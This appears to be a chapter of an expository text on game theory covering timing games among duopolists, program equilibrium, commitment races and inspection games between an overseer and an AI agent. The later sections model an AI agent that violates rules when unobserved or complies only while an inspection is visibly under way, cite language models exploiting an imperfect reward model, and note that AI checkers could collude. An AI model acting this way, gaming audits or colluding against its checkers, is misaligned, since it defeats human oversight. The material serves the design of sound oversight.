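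The two games thus give opposite predictions for quantity setters. With observable delay, a firm that moves early knows whether its rival is also moving early. It can produce 6 if the rival waits and 4 if not, so it risks nothing by announcing "early". With action commitment, it must pick a quantity before it knows whether the rival will wait. If both commit to 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything, which economists call Stackelberg warfare.

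### Both possible edges in one diagram

A diagram with one decision node per firm cannot represent either of these games. Firm 2's decision needs an arrow from firm 1's in case firm 1 leads, and firm 1's needs an arrow from firm 2's in case firm 2 leads. Only one firm can observe the other's decision in any one play, but the diagram must cover every possible play, so it needs both arrows. Together they form a loop, which an influence diagram cannot contain.

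As a construction for illustration, we can split each firm's choice into an early node, E, and a late node, L. The value of the early node is either a quantity or "wait". The value of the late node is a quantity that counts only if the firm waited. For action commitment, the arrows between decisions are

E1 → L1, E1 → L2, E2 → L1, E2 → L2

and all four decisions have arrows into both utility nodes. Every arrow between decisions runs from early to late, so the graph has no loop. Firm 1 leads when E1 is 6 and E2 is "wait", and firm 2 leads when these values are reversed.

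Backward induction works on this diagram much as it did in the T/B game. Neither firm sees the other's late decision when making its own, so the two decisions rely on each other and we must solve them together. If one firm has committed to x, the other replies with (12 − x)/2, and if both have waited, both produce 4. With these rules, the late nodes become chance nodes and only the early decisions remain.

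Observable delay needs two more decision nodes, T1 and T2, for the announcements. Each has arrows into all four quantity decisions. The important ones are T1 → E2 and T2 → E1, which mean that a firm setting its early quantity knows whether its rival is moving early too. Action commitment has no such arrows, so an early mover there risks warfare.

Some nodes in the construction go unused in a given play. A firm that has announced "late" still has an early quantity node, and its rival can see the value of that node, so the modeller must specify that the value has no effect on payoffs. The unused value causes no trouble in this example because each pair of announcements leads to only one equilibrium outcome. The graph also does not show that at most one firm can be a leader in any one play, because this follows from the payoffs.

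The same layout can show other reasons to wait. If demand is uncertain and firms learn it only in the second period, a chance node for demand has arrows into L1 and L2 but not into E1 or E2. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) describes earlier work by Sadanand and Sadanand on this case. Both firms wait and then choose simultaneously when the uncertainty is large, but either firm may also lead in equilibrium when it is smaller.

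### Which firm leads

Action commitment leaves open which of two identical firms will lead. Van Damme and Hurkens address this by giving the firms different costs. Suppose firm 1 now pays 2 for each unit it produces, while firm 2 still pays nothing. Firm 1's best quantity as leader is 4, and firm 2's is 7. If each firm can only commit to that quantity or wait, the payoffs are:

| | Firm 2 commits to 7 | Firm 2 waits |
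|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits to 4** | −4, 7 | 8, 16 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 2.3, 24.5 | 7.1, 21.8 |

Firm 1 gains 0.9 by leading instead of playing simultaneously, but it loses 6.3 by committing when firm 2 has also committed. Firm 2, which has lower costs, gains 2.7 by leading and loses 9 if both commit. Firm 2 should therefore commit if it thinks the chance that firm 1 commits is below 23%, whereas firm 1 should commit only if it thinks the chance that firm 2 commits is below 12%.

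Van Damme and Hurkens predict which firm will lead using risk dominance, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion for choosing between equilibria when players are unsure which one the others expect. In a two-by-two game, it selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. That product is 17 when firm 2 leads and 8 when firm 1 leads, so the criterion selects firm 2, the low-cost firm, as leader. Comparing these products does not always work when firms can commit to any quantity, so van Damme and Hurkens also analyse the full game and prove that the low-cost firm still leads. Total output and total profit are also larger when the low-cost firm leads than when the other firm does.

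When the firms compete on price, the low-cost firm again leads, although following is the better role. Van Damme and Hurkens explain that the high-cost firm gains more from following, so it waits longer, and the low-cost firm sets its price first. The two-by-two shortcut gives the wrong answer in this case.

The prediction for quantities depends on how many chances the firms have to commit. Suppose the firms have two periods in which they can commit before the final one. The low-cost firm can safely wait in the first period, because it expects to become the leader in the second. Knowing this, the high-cost firm commits immediately to stop its rival from leading. Adding another period would make the low-cost firm the leader again, and so on. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that a model with discrete periods is unsuitable when firms have several chances to commit.

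Von Stackelberg thought that theory could not generally determine which firm would lead, but he named a likely winner in one numerical example. If both firms tried to lead, the older firm would lose 593.75 and the more modern firm 487.50, so he expected the modern firm to outlast the other. The modern firm had lower unit costs but higher fixed costs, 600 against 500. Van Damme and Hurkens point out that the same argument would favour the older firm if the modern firm's fixed costs were substantially higher. Any figure above 706.25 would be enough. Van Damme and Hurkens's own criterion avoids this problem because a fixed cost that a firm must pay in any case does not affect what it gains or loses by committing.

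### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann tested quantity competition with a fixed move order in *Stackelberg beats Cournot* (2001). Quantities in their market are double those in the example above, and profits are four times as large. In theory, simultaneous players each produce 8 and earn 64, while a leader produces 12 and earns 72, and a follower produces 6 and earns 36.

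When partners changed every round, simultaneous players produced an average of 8.07, almost exactly as predicted. Leaders produced 10.19 and followers 8.32. Total output was therefore higher with a leader, as predicted, but followers produced much more than they should have. At these average quantities a leader would earn about 56 and a follower about 46, both less than in the simultaneous equilibrium.

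Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, let players choose their timing under the action-commitment rules. They recruited 70 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin and changed the pairs every round. Thirty participants played 30 rounds and could choose any whole quantity from 3 to 15, while the other 40 played 10 rounds and could choose only 6, 8 or 12.

| | Quantities from 3 to 15 | Only 6, 8 or 12 |
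|---|---|---|
| Decisions to commit early | 61% | 34% |
| Outcomes with one leader and one follower, as predicted | 5.4% | 5% |
| Outcomes with both producing 8 | 14.4% | 45% |

Players who committed early in the larger game chose the leader's quantity of 12 less than 10% of the time. Those who chose 12 earned an average of 32.5, compared with 59.4 for players who committed to 8 and 53.5 for players who waited.

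Followers made leading unprofitable by refusing to cut their output as much as theory predicts. In theory, a follower produces half a unit less for each extra unit the leader produces. In the first 15 rounds, followers cut only 0.15 units on average for each extra unit, and in the last 15 rounds they produced 0.44 units more. They had learned to reward leaders who held back and punish those who produced a lot, which moved them further from their best replies.

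In the smaller game, a follower that punished a leader's output of 12 by producing 8 instead of 6 lost only 4 points, while the leader lost 24. In 17 of the 27 cases where a leader produced 12, the follower produced more than its best reply. Huck and colleagues suggest that players disliked ending up with much less than their partner. Coordination problems cannot fully explain the results, because failures to coordinate were rare in the smaller game.

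Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, offer another explanation, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. With a realistic average number of steps, their model rules out the leader–follower equilibria. It produces simultaneous-play quantities, sometimes with delay, and commitments between the simultaneous quantity and the leader's. The model fits the early movers well but explains the followers less naturally, since they could see the leader's quantity and only had to find their best reply in a table.

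Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, tested whether the theory works better when there is a single equilibrium with equal payoffs. They used the observable-delay game, in which both firms should move early. In the same market as before, 70 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played for 30 rounds. Fifty met a new partner every round and 20 kept the same one.

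| Share of early choices | Prediction | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable delay, new partners | 100% | 57% | 69% | 72% |
| Observable delay, fixed partners | 100% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Action commitment, new partners | 50% | 56% | 65% | 62% |

The last row comes from the larger game in the Berlin experiment, where theory predicts that one firm in each pair commits and the other waits. With new partners, players behaved much the same in both timing games, although the theory makes opposite predictions for the two. Both players chose an output of 8 in 16% of pairs with observable delay and in 14.4% with action commitment.

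Part of the reason is that leading brought little advantage in practice. In the last ten rounds with new partners, leaders produced an average of 9.3 and followers 9.0, far from the predicted 12 and 6. Moving early still earned slightly more, 54.4 points against 49.9, yet players chose to wait more than a quarter of the time. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that some people prefer to put off decisions, and cite an earlier experiment in which people waited even when they would learn nothing from it.

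Players with fixed partners had other reasons to wait, since a late mover can see whether its partner is cooperating and punish it if it isn't. In the last ten rounds, those who moved late earned 60.3 on average, while those who moved early earned 50.3.

The theory also seems to fail when the firms have unequal costs. Fonseca, Huck and Normann tested van Damme and Hurkens's prediction that the low-cost firm leads, and Fonseca and colleagues report that simultaneous play was still the most common result. In all these experiments, firms choose quantities and the leader gains at the follower's expense. The experiments do not show how people choose their timing when both prefer sequential play, as price setters do.

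### Recent work on waiting

In a two-period model, a firm that wants to follow can wait only once. Recent models let firms move at any moment. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, analyse two retailers whose supply costs have risen but who still have stock bought at the old cost. Each earns money as long as it keeps its old price. If one raises its price first, the other gets all the customers and may earn even more, but its stock runs down faster and it incurs a penalty for being last, for example because it cannot fill all its orders.

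The game has no equilibrium in pure rules. A retailer that plans to move first can always gain by waiting a little longer, provided it still moves first. If both plan to move at the same moment, each risks the penalty and would do better to move just before the other. Stańczak and Struski prove that the game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which both retailers choose their dates at random.

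Suppose each retailer earns 1 a day while both keep the old price, and 2 a day while only its rival has raised its price. The new price just covers costs, the penalty is 5, and the retailers must move within ten days. In equilibrium, neither moves before about day 6.5, and each has a 50% chance of moving by day 8.6. After day 6.5, the income from waiting a little longer exactly balances the risk that the rival moves in the meantime. If the penalty were 10, price rises could begin as early as day 3.1.

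Stańczak and Struski also relate their model to other recent work. Karp, Schmidt, Simon and Streekstra (2025) developed a general framework for the timing and order of two players' moves in continuous time and applied it to price competition. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that players can end up trying to outwait each other when they monitor each other imperfectly.

The retailers move one after the other, but the diagram of their game has no edge between the two decisions, because each commits to a date at the start without seeing the other's. Stańczak and Struski justify this by noting that firms often schedule price changes in advance and find rescheduling costly. If a retailer could freely change its date after seeing its rival move, the diagram would need decision nodes at successive times, like the diagram for two drivers who watch each other at a junction. The equilibrium described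 above might then not be subgame perfect, because a retailer that has already incurred the penalty may want to keep the old price longer than it planned.

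## Several agents that can commit or read each other's programs

In the T/B game, agent 1 gets 11/3 if it can commit to a mixture of T and B. It can get more if its commitment can depend on agent 2's action. Suppose agent 2 moves first and agent 1 sees the action. Before agent 2 moves, agent 1 visibly commits to playing B after L, and to playing T with probability 0.99 after R. Agent 2 then gets 0 from L and 0.02 from R, so it plays R, and agent 1 gets 3.99. Agent 2 could have prevented this by committing to L first. Agent 1 could then do no better than T, which would give agent 1 a payoff of 2 and agent 2 a payoff of 1.

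### Commitments in sequence

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies agents that commit one after another. An absolute commitment is irrevocable and can depend on the other agents' commitments, including later ones ("if you commit to this, I will do that"). The paper's main example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that everyone can read and that its creator can no longer stop.

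A game is Stackelberg k-resilient if giving any k agents the power to commit, in any order, leaves the subgame-perfect payoffs unchanged. It is fully resilient if this holds when all the agents can commit.

One of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples has three agents. Agent 1 goes left or right. If it goes left, agent 3 chooses between outcomes W and X, and if it goes right, agent 2 chooses between Y and Z. The example only ranks the outcomes, so the numbers below run from 3 for an agent's favourite to 0 for its least favourite.

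| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (left, then agent 3 chooses) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| X (left, then agent 3 chooses) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Y (right, then agent 2 chooses) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Z (right, then agent 2 chooses) | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Without commitments, agent 3 would choose X and agent 2 would choose Y, so agent 1 goes right and the outcome is Y. Letting a single agent commit does not change this outcome, because agents 2 and 3 already get their favourite and agent 1 already moves first.

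Now suppose agent 1 commits first and agent 2 second. Agent 1 commits to going left unless agent 2 commits to Z. If agent 2 refuses, agent 3 will choose X and agent 2 will get 0. Agent 2 therefore commits to Z and gets 1, while agent 1 gets 3. The threat works only because agent 2 can commit. Otherwise agent 2 would choose Y whenever its turn came, and agent 1 could not demand a commitment to Z.

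If agent 3 can commit before agents 1 and 2, it can protect agent 2 by committing to choose W if agent 1 makes the threat. Agent 2 would then refuse, because refusing would give it a payoff of 2, and agent 1 would get 1. Agent 1 does better by dropping the threat, so the outcome is Y again.

Agent 3 cannot help if it commits last. Agent 1 demands that agent 2 commit to Z whatever agent 3 does afterwards. By the time agent 3 commits, agent 2 has already obeyed or refused, so agent 3 has no reason to bind itself to W when it prefers X. Agent 2 foresees this and commits to Z.

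| Order of commitments | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one agent only | Y | 2, 3, 3 |
| 1, 2 | Z | 3, 1, 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Y | 2, 3, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Z | 3, 1, 0 |

Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game resilient to k commitments is also resilient to fewer. A designer who finds a game resilient when everyone can commit therefore need not check smaller groups. The check is computationally intractable in general, although an efficient method exists for two agents who observe all earlier moves.

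They also find the problem in a published escrow contract for selling digital goods. The buyer pays in the price plus a deposit, and the seller pays in a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract tests whether the seller sent the right item, and whoever was at fault loses their deposit. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each deposit is 20. An honest trade leaves the buyer 40 better off. The seller can commit to sending a wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who complies loses the deposit but still ends up 20 better off, whereas one who refuses gains nothing. The seller earns 60 from the sale with or without the threat, so only a seller willing to hurt the buyer for no gain would make it. A second escrow contract, which uses a fallible arbiter, is fully resilient, partly because a false dispute might cost the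 seller money.

In a diagram, a commitment node C1 has an arrow to C2, and both have arrows to agent 1's action. The action can therefore depend on agent 2's later commitment without creating a loop. C1 needs many possible values, because each one must specify a response to every commitment that agent 2 might make.

### Rules that respond to each other

Two commitments made without a fixed order can be circular. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Their prices p1 and p2 would have to satisfy

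p1 = p2 − 50 and p2 = p1 − 50

which is impossible. A pair of actions that satisfies both rules is called a fixed point, and these advertisements have none.

Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. An advertisement then consists of a posted price and a rule that sets the retailer's sale price based on the rival's posted price. If both retailers post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the rival's posted price, both sell at $450.

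The same solution works for computer programs that read each other. Let P1 and P2 be the agents' decisions about which program to submit, and A1 and A2 the actions that the programs output. The arrows are

P1 → A1 ← P2 and P1 → A2 ← P2

and both actions have arrows into the utility nodes. A1 and A2 are chance nodes, since nobody decides anything after submitting the programs. No arrow joins P1 and P2, because the agents choose their programs simultaneously. If each program instead observed the other's reply, the diagram would need A1 → A2 and A2 → A1, which form a loop. The observed node must therefore contain the source code. Each program must also be certain to stop and output an action, or A1 and A2 would have no values.

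### Program equilibrium

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which agents choose programs. Suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets −1. Without programs, defecting is better whatever the other agent does. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise.

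If both agents submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. If one agent submits anything else, the other agent's program defects, so the agent that deviated gets at most 0. The comparison involves no circular prediction because it uses only the other program's text, not a prediction of what that program will do. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since both agents can submit programs that always defect.

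The text comparison is fragile because a single extra space in one program makes both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead use mathematical logic, with programs that look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how Andrew Critch ensured that such programs stop by limiting the length of the proofs they search for.

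A program of this kind cooperates with its own copy if the limit on proof length is large enough, though mutual defection may also seem possible. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If P has a proof, the program finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The proof system can prove this implication, and Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and cooperates.

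Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when this program, which defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, meets one that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the second cooperates, receiving −1. A proof checker has confirmed the argument.

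Programs can also simulate each other. To keep the simulations from nesting forever, each program has a small probability of acting without simulating. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every earlier program in the chain copies that move.

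### What conditional commitments can achieve

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that such commitments can support. The limit is the payoff that an agent can secure even if the other tries to hold it down:

v1 = min over σ2 of max over σ1 of E[U1 | σ1, σ2]

where σ1 and σ2 are the agents' mixtures of actions, and similarly for agent 2. In the T/B game, v1 is 2 and v2 is 2/3. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any finite two-player game, one can construct a set of commitment devices whose equilibria yield every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each agent at least this minimum. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. The devices are voluntary, so either agent can decline to use one and simply play the original game.

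In the T/B game, agent 1 could end up with anything from 2 to 11/3, and agent 2 with anything from 2/3 to 2. The upper limit for agent 1 is the same as when it alone commits to a mixture. (The 3.99 at the start of this section is out of reach here because agent 1 does not see agent 2's action before choosing its own.)

Tennenholtz had already proved a partial version, in which the programs randomise independently. Kalai and colleagues show what this leaves out with a game in which two players can each fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if neither does. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If the players randomise independently and get equal average payoffs, they can average at most 3.125 each, by fighting with probability 5/8. A shared coin toss to decide who fights would give each an average of 5.

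The devices can produce the toss without a mediator. Each player submits a proposed lottery, a fallback action and a number between 0 and 1. If the lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the result. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other cannot bias the draw. If the lotteries differ, both players use their fallback action, which here is to fight, so a player who deviates gets at most 2.

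*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to agents who have private information and can make revealing it conditional on the other agents' commitments. None of these results determines which equilibrium the agents will reach. Kalai and colleagues point out that two people are unlikely to sign the same contract unless they can talk first.

### When programs can read only part of each other

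Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a signal about their opponent. They prove that if each agent can change what its program does without changing the signal, the pure equilibria give only the outcomes of the original game. For example, testing a program on a few inputs deters nothing if the program can recognise the tests and behave differently elsewhere.

They then simulated a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs and varied the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals reflected behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When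 programs required 50% confidence, the threshold was 14%, and when they required certainty, cooperation needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

### Commitment races

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each goes straight with probability 1/10, so they crash 1% of the time and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel before the other chooses, that driver gets 1, because the other does better to swerve than to crash.

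In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that this advantage will make agents commit too soon. Suppose that before the game each driver can either wait and see or commit to going straight without knowing whether the other is doing the same.

| | Driver 2 commits | Driver 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 commits** | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| **Driver 1 waits** | −1, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

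As in the firms' timing games, there are equilibria in which one driver commits and the other waits. If neither driver is the natural one to commit, the symmetric equilibrium is more plausible. In it, each driver commits with probability 0.11, the chance of a crash rises to about 2%, and each driver's expected payoff is −0.2. The option to commit makes both worse off. A second early opportunity to commit would raise the chance of a crash to about 3%.

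Kokotajlo's "first" and "later" refer to how much an agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not to clock time. An agent that thinks longer may discover a commitment it will have to give in to, so it has a reason to bind itself before thinking things through. In his example, two advanced AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. Their definitions of fairness differ slightly, so when they meet years later, they are locked into a war. Tennenholtz's text comparison could fail similarly in chicken. If each program swerves only when the other's text is identical to its own, and their programmers have worded them differently, both go straight.

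One objection is that a capable agent would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before the agent has had time to become wise about such matters. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that software can make binding and credible commitments far more easily than people can. He says he is not sure the problem is big.

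*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that an agent can resist pressure by committing before it simulates its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post still makes the more modest claim that its method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argues that conditional commitments make cooperation possible but can also lock in incompatible demands. In its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni proposes changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever those strategies were. For instance, the two drivers might agree to use padded cars but drive exactly as they would have in ordinary ones. Crashes would then do less damage, and neither driver would gain an advantage. If the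 drivers took more risks because of the padding, they could lose the benefit. DiGiovanni acknowledges that agents may lock in commitments that rule out such an agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives efficient methods for finding these agreements in some cases and proves that other cases are computationally hard.

A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would let agents withdraw commitments that clash. But each agent would still prefer the other to withdraw, so the delay could become another game of chicken.

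### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled.

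They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. This happened ten times in each of ten runs. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

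From the second set of programs onwards, another model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of the agents' responses as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

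These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense, because repeated play can support cooperation even when the agents cannot read each other's code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first set and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple rules that respond to the opponent's past actions, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

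## An inspector and an AI agent: four arrangements of who observes whom

An inspector that cannot read an AI agent's program can still check some of its work. Suppose the agent can comply with a rule or violate it, and the inspector can inspect or not. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Not inspected | Inspected |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
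| **Violates** | 1, −10 | −4, −4 |

The inspector loses 1 by inspecting a compliant agent, 10 if a violation goes unnoticed, and 4 if an inspection catches it. The agent prefers to violate only when the inspector does not inspect, and the inspector prefers to inspect only when the agent violates. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure actions, as in matching pennies.

For an AI agent, these payoffs can be training rewards. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that an agent has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes it more likely. The agent does not have to reason about rewards.

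### Four diagrams

Let A be the agent's decision and I the inspector's. With no edge between A and I, neither player sees the other's choice. If the inspector inspects with probability p, the agent expects (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p from violating and 0 from complying, so it is indifferent at p = 0.2. If the agent violates with probability q, the inspector expects −1 − 3q from inspecting and −10q from not inspecting, which are equal at q = 1/7. In the only equilibrium, the inspector inspects 20% of the time, the agent violates about 14% of the time, and the inspector's expected payoff is −10/7, or about −1.43.

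An edge I → A lets the agent see whether an inspection is under way. The agent complies during an inspection and violates otherwise. The inspector therefore gets −1 if it inspects and −10 if it doesn't, so it always inspects.

In the third arrangement, the inspector commits to an audit rate. The agent learns the rate but not whether the inspector will look at this piece of work. This is rule observation, so the diagram has a node for the announced rate, with arrows to I and A, but no arrow from I to A. At a rate of 20%, violating earns the agent 0, so under the usual tie-breaking convention it complies. The inspector's expected payoff is then −0.2. A lower rate would make violating profitable, and a higher one would waste inspections.

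With the edge A → I, the inspector sees the agent's action before choosing its own. It inspects after a violation, because −4 is better than −10, and does nothing after compliance. The agent foresees this and complies, so the inspector gets 0. The inspector doesn't need to commit to inspecting violations, because doing so is already in its interest. But the diagram assumes that the inspector learns of every violation without losing any payoff and in time to limit the damage, so "inspecting" here means intervening.

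| What the agents observe | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees anything | 20% | 14% | −1.43 |
| Agent sees whether an inspection is under way | 100% | 0% | −1 |
| Agent sees only the announced rate | 20% | 0% | −0.2 |
| Inspector sees the agent's action | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The agent gets 0 in every row, so only the inspector's payoff depends on the arrangement.

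### Full compliance at the same audit rate

The first and third rows have the same audit rate, 20%, but the agent violates only in the first. At that rate, the inspector expects −0.2 if the agent complies and −8.8 if it violates. In simultaneous play the agent violates one time in seven, so the inspector's average is −1.43.

The agent's incentives are the same in both rows, since violating earns it 0 on average either way, but the inspector's reason for inspecting differs. Without a commitment, the inspector inspects only if violations are common enough to make it worthwhile. If the agent always complied, the inspector would stop, and the agent would then start to violate. An inspector committed to an inspection rate keeps inspecting even when it expects to find no violations.

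Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, considered an inspector that can announce its inspection probabilities in advance. The other side cannot openly threaten to break its word, because it has already promised to comply. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, survey the field that grew out of arms-control problems like this one and show that leadership applies naturally to inspection, where the inspector announces and commits.

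Von Stengel (2014) proves the general result in *Recursive Inspection Games* for the case where each side has two actions. The result requires the circular preferences described above and an inspector that prefers compliance to violation at the inspection rate that makes the other side indifferent between them. The inspector then commits to the same inspection rate as in simultaneous play, the other side complies, and only the inspector's payoff rises.

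As with the railway's ticket checks, a slightly higher inspection rate removes the tie and lowers the inspector's expected payoff only slightly, to −0.21 at a rate of 21%. At 19%, the agent always violates and the inspector expects −8.86, so an inspector that is unsure of the agent's payoffs should err towards inspecting too often.

### What a larger penalty changes

Suppose the penalty increases, so that an inspected violation gives the agent −9 or −99 instead of −4.

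| Agent's payoff if caught | Audit rate | Inspector gets in simultaneous play | Inspector gets with an announced rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 20% | −1.43 | −0.2 |
| −9 | 10% | −1.43 | −0.1 |
| −99 | 1% | −1.43 | −0.01 |

In simultaneous play, the larger penalty reduces inspections but not violations. The agent still violates one time in seven, because that rate makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and the penalty doesn't change the inspector's payoffs. Reducing the inspector's loss from inspecting a compliant agent does reduce violations. If that loss were only 0.5, the agent would violate one time in 13, and the inspector would expect −0.77. With an announced rate, the agent always complies, so a larger penalty only lets the inspector inspect less often.

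Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of two AI systems. A solver produces answers and an auditor decides whether to check them. Neither commits to anything, and neither sees the other's choice. In the only equilibrium,

share of aligned answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Here r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer, r_audit is the reward it gives up to run an audit, and r_fp is the reward it loses from a false alarm. Ω is what the solver gains from a misaligned answer, and r_A − r_M is its penalty, meaning how much less reward it receives when an audit finds one. The penalty appears only in the second line. With r_catch = 7, r_audit = 1, r_fp = 0, Ω = 1 and r_A − r_M = 5, the formulas give 6/7 and 0.2, as in the illustration.

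People only partly follow this prediction. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that larger punishments reduce inspection, but that offenders also respond to them more than the equilibrium predicts. A larger penalty may therefore deter some violations even without a commitment.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies the case with commitment. Its agents are applicants for benefits or credit, not AI systems. The principal, such as a welfare agency, commits to an audit probability for each type of claim, and applicants see these probabilities before deciding what to claim. Das and colleagues prove that larger penalties or cheaper audits never hurt the principal. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve its audit probabilities, which saves money without changing any applicant's incentives.

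They also assume that if the applicants' game has several equilibria, the applicants play the one that is worst for the principal. In one example, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. Someone who falsely claims 2 loses 4 if audited, so honesty is the better choice once the audit rate exceeds 25%. The principal gets almost 15/8 at a rate just above 25%, but only 1/4 at exactly 25%, because everyone may then claim 2. Since the principal can get as close to 15/8 as it likes but never reach it, Das and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy, in time that grows with the square of the number of types. Their simulations also show that honesty can cost too much to enforce, and that when most applicants are entitled to the highest payment, it may be best to let everyone claim it.

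In theory, an inspector that can commit should combine very rare audits with very large penalties. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that this works poorly when the agent is a language model in training. Their models learned from an imperfect reward model, which sometimes rewarded answers that were not really better. The experimenters fixed an audit probability and a fine in advance. An audited answer received a more accurate reward, minus the fine if the imperfect reward had been too high by more than a set tolerance. The language model saw only the resulting rewards, not the probability or the fine.

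Wang and colleagues varied the audit probability but kept the expected fine constant, so under standard deterrence theory the results should have been equal. But raising the probability from 2% to 20% increased the rate at which judge models preferred the trained model's answers by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. Deterrence may not fully explain this, because more frequent audits also replace more of the flawed rewards with accurate ones. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to rely on a 1% audit rate and an enormous penalty when the agent has to learn the rate from experience.

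### Inspections that must stretch across time or targets

The inspector often has a fixed number of inspections instead of a cost for each. Von Stengel solves such games for any number of periods. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the agent can see whether it has been used. The agent may violate once, for a payoff of 1 if unnoticed and −4 if caught. The inspector's payoff is −1 for a missed violation and −0.4 for a caught one.

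The inspector should use its inspection in the first period with probability 1/6 and otherwise save it for the second. If it cannot commit to this, the agent violates in the first period with probability 5/8, and the inspector's expected payoff is −0.625. If it can commit, the agent complies for as long as the inspection remains available, which raises the inspector's expected payoff to −1/6. As in the one-period game, commitment does not change the inspection probabilities.

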